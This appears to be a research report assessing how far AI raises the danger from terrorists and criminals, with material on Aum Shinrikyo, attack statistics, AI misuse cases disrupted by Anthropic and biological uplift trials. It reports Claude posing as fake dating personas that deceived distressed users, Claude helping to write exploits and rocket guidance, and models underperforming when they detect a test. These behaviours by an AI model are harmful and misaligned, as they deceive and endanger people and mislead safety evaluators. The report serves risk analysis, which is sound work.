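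Apocalyptic terrorists believe the world must be destroyed to be saved. James Ellison, who led an American militia called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, thought that a race war would bring about the Second Coming of Christ. Radical ecoterrorists want humanity gone for the sake of the rest of nature. The Gaia Liberation Front, for example, calls humankind an "alien species" in its manifesto. A third kind, whom Torres calls misguided moral actors, includes some negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. Taken literally, this seems to imply that painless extinction is desirable, since the dead do not suffer. Finally, idiosyncratic actors have private reasons or simply want to kill as many people as possible before they die. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill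 mankind. Torres also included machine superintelligence, which this report treats as misalignment.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later separated motives from goals. Someone may aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. This revision includes people who would not press the button, such as Kaczynski, who wanted industrial civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to die out. By Bostrom's definition of devastation, an attacker with any of the four goals could belong to the apocalyptic residual, so the button test would undercount that group.

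Goals also affect the choice of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. A weapon that left the planet uninhabitable would not have served that plan.

A list of dangerous beliefs does not show how many believers would act on them. Many apocalyptic groups are content to wait for God or nature to bring about the destruction. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. But in 2025, a man used a conventional bomb to attack a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in the name of a related ideology that opposes bringing new life into the world.

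### What the records show

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 2,944 terrorist attacks and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, the fewest deaths since its data begin in 2007. The average attack killed 1.8 people, and only one attack killed more than 100. Nearly all of this violence was part of wars and insurgencies, and just 1% of the deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. Terrorists killed 57 people in Western countries.

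The averages hide large differences between years. Each year's deadliest attack killed 120 people in 2025, 237 in 2024 and over 1,100 in 2023, so a few quiet years are weak evidence of how bad the worst attack could be. The data may also omit some of the people who matter most here. As Kallenborn and Ackerman note, many scholars count violence as terrorism only if it is meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message, and someone who wants to kill everyone may have none of these aims.

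Attackers rarely use unconventional weapons. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons featured in 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*. Counts vary with what researchers include. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents over the same period. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 565 events with unconventional weapons between 1990 and 2020, of which 123 involved biological agents.

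Recorded bioterrorism and biocrimes have killed few people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a review that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. Many of these were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the anthrax letters of 2001 caused deaths, killing five people. The 24 biocrimes killed one person in total. The largest biological attack by number of victims was the contamination of salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon in 1984, which made 751 people ill.

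Chemical attacks have been more common and somewhat deadlier. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* lists 353 incidents with 44 deaths. The death count is probably a little low, since it includes only seven deaths from the Tokyo subway attack, while other sources give 13 or 14.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo attack, made the most extensive known attempt by any non-state group to develop biological weapons. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. The studio's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, later took the name Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers would avert a coming apocalypse, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have come after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of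 dollars and won very few votes.

Asahara's aim was probably not human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that he wanted to incite an apocalyptic war from which he would emerge as a new Christ, a role that requires living followers. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the Tokyo attack, concluded that they expected others to cause the apocalypse and hoped to rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Even if Asahara did not want extinction, he was willing to kill very large numbers of people.

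He also had the means to try. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Sopko and Edelman put its assets at more than $1 billion in a 1995 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, which a blog reposted in 2013 as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult*. Its recruits included scientists and at least one medical doctor. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and started a doctorate in virology.

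Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. In 1990, cult members drove trucks around Tokyo and sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but nobody fell ill. In 1993, they tried anthrax but had only a strain used in vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police collected samples that nobody tested until after the cult's subway attack. Bleek thinks that the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous organism in either case, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at a later step.

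Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from interviews with its former leaders, some of them on death row. The interviews were done for CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Danzig stressed that biology demands practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo, a virologist by training, lacked that feel for bacteria. Danzig thought a suitably trained person could make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

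The cult's chemists had more success. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing about 20 people and injuring thousands. The attacks were terrible crimes, but the toll was small for a group that had so much money, spent several years on the effort, and had a leader who hoped for an apocalypse.

Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and money to pursue biological weapons but failed, though one strange cult's failure doesn't show how hard it would be for others. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. The cult wasn't discouraged by its repeated failures. Its leader, Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and turned to other weapons.

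### Why attempts are rare

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants mass death. The motives in the table and the scarcity of failed attempts both support this. If thousands of people wanted to spread disease and lacked only the skill, we might expect many clumsy efforts like Aum's. Bleek knows of only two non-state attempts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

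But lack of skill can also keep the number of attempts low, because people who expect to fail may never begin. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had advocated biological weapons in his manifesto. No evidence has emerged that he obtained any, and he killed with a bomb and guns. A database of attacks would list his as conventional, although his writings suggest he would have considered something worse. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of groups that wanted to end the world have far exceeded their abilities.

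Simpler weapons also serve most attackers well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative, because a new weapon that fails wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may expose its members. A truck or a rifle already produces the fear and publicity most of them want. This explanation would still hold if AI made biological weapons somewhat easier, since they would remain harder to use than a truck.

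Attackers who need help also risk being informed on, and everyone in the group has to share the aim, or at least not object to it. Kallenborn and Ackerman find this reassuring, because few ideologies could persuade several people to work together for the end of the world. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that lone attackers in the West were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more, and committed 93% of the fatal attacks there over the last five years. Aum is a partial exception, since about a dozen members of its inner circle committed murders from 1989 onwards and the police did not stop the group until 1995. Bleek thinks these early crimes bound members together, because anyone who wanted to leave was already implicated.

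The remaining explanation is that people with the necessary skill have too much to lose. This is hard to test separately, because records of attacks can't distinguish a biologist deterred by the thought of prison from one who never considers mass murder.

These explanations overlap, and no data set shows how much each contributes. The answer matters a great deal for AI, because a capable model could change a lot if attacks are rare mainly because people lack skill or need accomplices, but would change little if the main reason is that few people want to cause mass harm or that those who do are satisfied with guns.

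### Would AI break the link between ability and motive?

Amodei combines two of these explanations. He argues that the ability to kill many people and the desire to do so are negatively correlated, so few people have both. He predicts that if AI removed the limits on ability, a substantial number of less able people would attempt such attacks, as they already do with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings.

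Amodei's reply about selection correctly explains why educated terrorists don't refute a negative correlation between training and the desire to kill many people. Suppose that 5% of the general population has the training an attack requires, but only 1% of would-be mass killers do. Everyone who succeeds will still be highly trained. But a list of educated attackers doesn't support the correlation either, because it would look the same if would-be killers were as well trained as everyone else. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know about the people who wanted to attack and never managed it.

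Between 2022 and 2025, security services stopped 97% of terrorist plots that involved a minor, compared with 68% of those that involved only adults. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the difference partly to young people's poorer planning. This suggests that ability affects who succeeds even with simple weapons, as Amodei's selection argument assumes. The figures do not show whether the desire to kill is rarer among skilled people.

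Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who appears to have sent the anthrax letters, was an insider with expertise, legitimate access to dangerous material and a career to lose. His case shows that the correlation between ability and restraint is far from perfect. An AI model would have added little to what he already knew. Amodei notes that it might still help such a person attempt something larger, but safeguards aimed at beginners would not address the threat from insiders who already have the necessary knowledge and access.

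Aum suggests another weakness in the argument. A group can bring skill and motive together by changing what skilled people want, without help from technology. Aum's scientists did not join to kill. According to Bleek, the cult attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose, and it gradually became more violent. Changing people this way is slow and conspicuous and needs a leader like Asahara, whereas a lone attacker with a capable AI model could skip the process.

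Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about biological attacks is that disturbed people may not carry them out even if they can. An attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not resemble the military fantasies that many killers have. It might also take months of patience. He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient, and that the kinds of violence people choose change over time. In the United States, serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He attributes this shift to imitation, since no new technology explains it. If he is right, an available method can go unused for decades and then become popular. Amodei thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible, but he considers the risk serious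 when added up over several years and millions of people.

The negative correlation between motive and ability is plausible, but no one has measured it. Amodei's conclusion does not entirely depend on it, since giving more people the skill to cause mass harm would increase the danger even if motive and ability were unrelated.

### Can chatbots strengthen harmful intentions?

A chatbot might help to create or harden harmful aims, as well as changing what people with such aims can do. Recruitment into extremist movements has usually depended on friends, relatives or a charismatic recruiter. CSIS warns that a chatbot could take over part of this role by answering questions, validating grievances and encouraging commitment over a long period, especially with someone who is isolated. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly offered a guide to using chatbots to radicalise potential recruits.

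The guide is evidence that extremists are interested in the method, but not that it works. Byman and Subrahmanian offer analysis rather than experimental evidence. They caution that most isolated people never become terrorists and that exposure to extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself. A chatbot may mainly reinforce a course someone has already taken.

Faster radicalisation is weak evidence too. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* puts the average time to radicalise at 18 months in 2005, 13 months in 2016 and potentially weeks now. The institute's press release, *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*, gives 16 months in 2002 and "a few months today", so the figures are at best approximate. Both documents attribute the change mainly to online propaganda, recommendation algorithms and young people's vulnerabilities. Much of the drop in radicalisation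 time also came before chatbots were widely used.

If chatbots do have an effect, it could weaken one of the protections described above. A person radicalised by other people has contacts who may talk to the police or talk them out of an attack. Someone who moves from a grievance to a plan in private conversation with a chatbot may have no such contacts, and the company that runs the chatbot could be the only outsider able to notice.

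## What have people with harmful aims done with AI so far?

As of late 2026, people with harmful aims have used AI mostly for crimes that were already common, especially fraud, data theft and extortion. A smaller number have used it to plan violence with ordinary weapons. No public record shows that AI helped a private person or group carry out a mass killing with a biological or chemical weapon.

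Much of the detailed evidence comes from AI developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company found among users of its Claude models and shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they mainly show what is possible.

### Fraud and sexual abuse imagery

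A China-based app studio used Claude to automate romance fraud, which used to require a person at the keyboard for each conversation. The studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and had it pose as most of the people users could chat with, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting. The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to appear on video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do.

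Claude's personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone who wrote one message a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to do the same without AI. AI let the studio carry out an old kind of deception without paying most of those wages.

No single conversation revealed the scheme, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Claude stayed in character even when users disclosed serious illness or distress. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used to make profile pictures and suggest replies for the hired workers to send.

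Police and courts are often a better source of information on sexual abuse imagery than developers, because offenders can run image generators on their own computers. In October 2024, a British court jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, some of which he sold. Police caught him after he discussed his work with an undercover officer in an online chatroom. Editing the photographs by hand would have taken more skill and far more time.

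### Hacking and extortion

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. Claude helped write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. AI agents also searched the targets for weaknesses. From one campaign-management platform, the attacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

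The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine to expose people linked to the targeted political movement. It combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers, and anyone on the dark web could search it by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a paid AI service, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

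Anthropic says campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the amount of work, but it is less clear that AI turned a beginner into an expert, since this person also built a custom tool for finding and rotating stolen keys. A capable hacker working alone might have managed some of the break-ins without AI, but probably could not have carried out 14 and built a search engine within a few months.

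Criminals who hack for money have made similar gains in speed. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords that programmers had left in the code. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate that had broken into a software company took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

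These attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. People also chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they coordinate AI tools than in technical skill. The most common use was writing malware and other attack tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

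### State-backed groups

State-backed hackers use many of the same methods as private hackers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The operators also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes state from private hackers better than sophistication does.

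Resources still matter, as a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

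By comparison, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. The Binance theft was at least 2,500 times larger, so a combined total would mostly reflect North Korea's activity rather than what AI has done for ordinary criminals.

Some groups are hard to classify as private or state actors. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators. Two of them were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a security company. In northern Yemen, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, which it then test-fired. The test apparently failed, and within hours the engineers were asking Claude why. They were also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km, which is more typical of a state or an army than of a small private group.

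Anthropic describes five biological cases, including research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and on adapting bird flu to mammals. The people involved were working scientists, several with state funding or links to state institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with analysis and planning.

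The biosecurity specialist David Stiefel, commenting on these cases in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, writes that the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is true of fraud and hacking. The biology cases show that scientists hid risky research from AI companies, but not whether any of those scientists wanted to hurt anyone.

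### Propaganda

AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but finding an audience remains difficult. Anthropic removed an account it traced to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, but few real people seem to have read them.

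Most of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report struggled to reach real people. Those that reached the most had state media distributing their material, for instance through a radio station in the Central African Republic linked to Russia's Wagner Group. A private extremist can generate a thousand articles but has no comparable way to distribute them.

Terrorist groups may get more from AI, because they can succeed by persuading only a few people. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the main uses of AI in terrorism, since AI can quickly produce customised text, images, video and translations. The amount of such material extremists make is weak evidence of how many people it persuades.

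### Planning violence

On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself inside a rented Tesla Cybertruck that he had rigged to explode outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven other people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing, which they discovered only during their investigation. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. He was in the US Army's special forces and could probably have built a similar device without ChatGPT.

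An article in Small Wars Journal reports a notable rise during 2025 in the number of terrorists and violent extremists who used AI tools to plan, research and prepare attacks. It compares these tools to the forums and messaging apps that lone attackers already used for advice.

The most extensive evidence of use by an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge-affiliated researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, including the Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions used AI to help with weapons, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that her interviewees said this use began years earlier.

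Juelich told AFP that the factions trained people to use AI and set up units to work with it, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. One former ISWAP member described foreign trainers who gathered the group's top people and demonstrated a chatbot with a projector. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that another former member told Juelich the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send small, coordinated units into battle, after forces of 200 had suffered heavy losses.

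Commanders might have drawn that lesson from the losses alone. The interviews are better evidence that fighters used chatbots than of how many battles the advice decided. Boko Haram is also a poor model for the small private groups that concern writers such as Amodei, because it is an insurgent army that can spare people for an AI unit, whereas a lone attacker has to depend on whatever the chatbot offers.

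### What the incident tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, keeps a tracker of cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. This means that AI helped someone prepare or carry out a plot; using it only to make propaganda does not count. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reports that the tracker contains more than 30 public cases, which involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

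A linked death is a death in an attack for which the perpetrator used AI. Suppose a gunman who already owns his weapons asks a chatbot when a shopping centre is busiest and then kills ten people there. All ten deaths are linked to AI, but he might have killed as many after checking the opening hours himself. An investigator could say that AI caused a death only with reason to believe that, without it, the attack would have failed, killed fewer people or never happened.

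It can be doubtful whether AI contributed to an incident at all. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed rules on ten incidents. One is a near-miss with a chemical or biological weapon, but investigators had not confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. In another, AI might have helped to detect the plan but did not contribute to the harm.

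The 70 deaths may therefore include some that AI did not cause. The tracker also relies on public cases, so it may miss other deaths linked to AI. If chatbots improved Boko Haram's tactics as much as its former members say, the resulting deaths could far exceed 70, and nobody is likely to record them one by one.

### What the record misses

Developers see only what happens on their own services. The dating-app studio divided its work among several companies' models, so no single company saw all of it. Some customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their data, and the platform serving the chikungunya researchers used such a service to hide its content. Developers receive no logs from models that people run on their own computers. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation software that worked offline, so banning its accounts did not stop it from using the software.

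Careless people are also easier to detect. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated, because more skilled people disguise their requests as legitimate work. Lists of banned accounts therefore probably underrepresent skilled people, whereas Amodei noted the opposite bias among known terrorists.

Court records avoid some of these problems but arrive late. A trial in 2026 may concern a plot from 2024 and a chatbot that is obsolete by then. Police also have to look for AI use to find it, so part of the rise in reported cases may come from investigators starting to check suspects' chat histories.

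Companies also choose what to publish. Reporting the abuse they stopped makes them look vigilant, while reporting nothing may make them look safer than they are. In its report, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI labs, some of them its competitors, of copying Claude's abilities without permission. Its account of criminals may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence. Because the published cases are selected, no one can use them to work out the share of users who are harmful, which is q in the simple model.

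### Has AI changed terrorism?

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI but doubt that it has changed terrorism much. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical, based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. It adds that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that instructions for bombs and 3D-printed guns are already easy to find online. CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

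The record largely supports them so far. Vision of Humanity reports that even the Boko Haram study describes AI as a force multiplier that makes existing tactics more efficient, not as a source of new kinds of terrorism.

But the sceptics' account of what terrorists like is also a reason to expect them to adopt chatbots, which are cheap, need little training and can answer questions about almost anything. Juelich found that Boko Haram had taken up AI much faster and more systematically than earlier analysis suggested. Broekaret and Clarke, who reject both panic and complacency about jihadists' use of AI, note that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire attackers they never meet. Tools that make planning easier are especially useful to these attackers, who have no commander or trainer to ask.

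AI can also lead to more deaths by making attackers more efficient, even if it doesn't transform their methods. A group that succeeds twice as often with ordinary bombs does twice the damage. For catastrophic weapons, the important question is whether AI can get someone past a step where they would otherwise fail. Past attacks with ordinary weapons provide little evidence about this, but controlled studies of uplift try to measure it.

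The record may also be outdated as evidence about the strongest models. None of the malicious hacking described in Anthropic's report used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable classes of model. Anthropic attributes this to their stricter safeguards, but attackers may have found the older models good enough.

### Predictions about the first major attack

On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Juelich and other researchers. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and ask which decisions led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

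Casper explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, since these are the risks that AI companies and government institutes mainly test for. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

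A fixed threshold makes a prediction harder to reinterpret after the event, but people can still disagree about what its other terms mean. The Binance theft cost more than $1 billion and involved a hijacked AI tool, but it was a robbery, not terrorism in the usual sense. A cyberattack by a group with both financial and political motives would be harder to classify.

The expectation about models is harder to test. Open-weight models and poorly safeguarded closed ones cover most of the ways an attacker could get help. The main exception is a closed model with good safeguards, but if those safeguards failed to prevent an attack, almost everyone would then call them poor. A fair test would require someone to rate the leading models' safeguards before any attack. Investigators would then have to find out which model the attackers had used, which could be difficult if the attackers had run it on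 their own computer and then destroyed the computer.

The nine predictions do not cover conventional attacks. If a chatbot helped to plan a bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass Casper's threshold for a major event but would not confirm or refute any of the nine. It would also be much more like the attacks recorded so far than an engineered pandemic would. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so.

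## How much does AI add to what a harmful person can do?

AI now greatly increases what an attacker can do through a computer. By December 2026, the strongest models could take over a fairly well-secured simulated network without human help. How much AI adds to a biological attack is much less certain. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI completed a demanding project about as rarely as beginners with only the internet, but the trial used models from mid-2025.

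### How researchers measure uplift

A typical uplift trial randomly assigns people to two groups and gives both the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Without the second group, researchers would credit AI with successes that people could have achieved with a search engine. Some trials instead compare a new model with one already available. This measures marginal risk, the risk that releasing the new model adds to the risk from existing tools.

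The result also depends on who takes part and what task they are given. A beginner may not notice that a model's answer is wrong, and an expert who could correct it may not have needed the help. Nobody can ethically test a real attack, so researchers substitute a written plan, a quiz, a harmless experiment or a simulated computer network. Each substitute leaves out something an attacker would face, such as having to buy materials without attracting attention.

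AI could help more people do what skilled attackers can already do, or it could help skilled attackers do something worse than anyone has managed before. In the simple model of attacks used earlier, the first effect raises s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while the second can leave s unchanged and raise the number of deaths per success. Trials with beginners measure only the first effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They already know how to work in a laboratory, so the failures of beginners are weak evidence of how these experts would do.

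### Planning a biological project

The early controlled studies tested models that are now obsolete. In 2024, the American research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 the same year with 50 experts and 50 students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the trial found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

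Trials with 2025 models found much larger effects on written and computer-based work. In one trial, described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, non-experts wrote plans for a difficult virology experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on biology questions and programming tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory.

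| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | AI group compared with internet group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Non-experts | Write an experimental plan | Frontier models, none later than October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan (interval 2.8 to 7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Eight sets of questions and computer tasks | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 4.2 times as accurate |
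| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |

AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Suppose 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which means 54% of the AI group would succeed. That is 2.7 times the internet group's success rate, which is still a large effect.

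Zhang and colleagues also found that beginners with AI outperformed experts on some tasks. But only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, and most of the other 47 did a single task each. A beginner can also score well on a quiz by copying a correct answer from the model. That is uplift if an attacker needs the answer, but it does not show that the beginner could use it.

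AISI had some AI-written plans checked in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible. The remaining question is whether a beginner could carry one out.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave safety training but no scientific help, so participants had to choose their own methods and materials. One group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

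Only four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the internet group completed the three core tasks. With two more finishers, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

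The tasks were harder than expected. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

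There were signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. It still suggests that AI from mid-2025 was unlikely to triple a beginner's chance of success at a typical task.

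The effect was much weaker than test scores had suggested. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as one of the researchers wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). The participants' chat logs help to explain the gap. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

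The trial was easier than a real attack in important ways, because the laboratory was fully equipped, the materials were in stock, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home, work with others and use a better model. The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate of how many beginners could build a weapon, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that AI doesn't help.

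Earlier laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better.

### Tests of newer models

Developers' tests of stronger models give less direct evidence, because many of them cover only questions and plans. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' reports, calls biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". On a test of practical virology problems, leading models score around 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. But in one developer's 2026 trial, assessors found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic's Mythos model did better than three-quarters of the human participants in a biological design exercise, though this tells us more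 about what experts could do with AI than about what beginners could.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then perform below their ability. A weak result may therefore understate how much a model can help.

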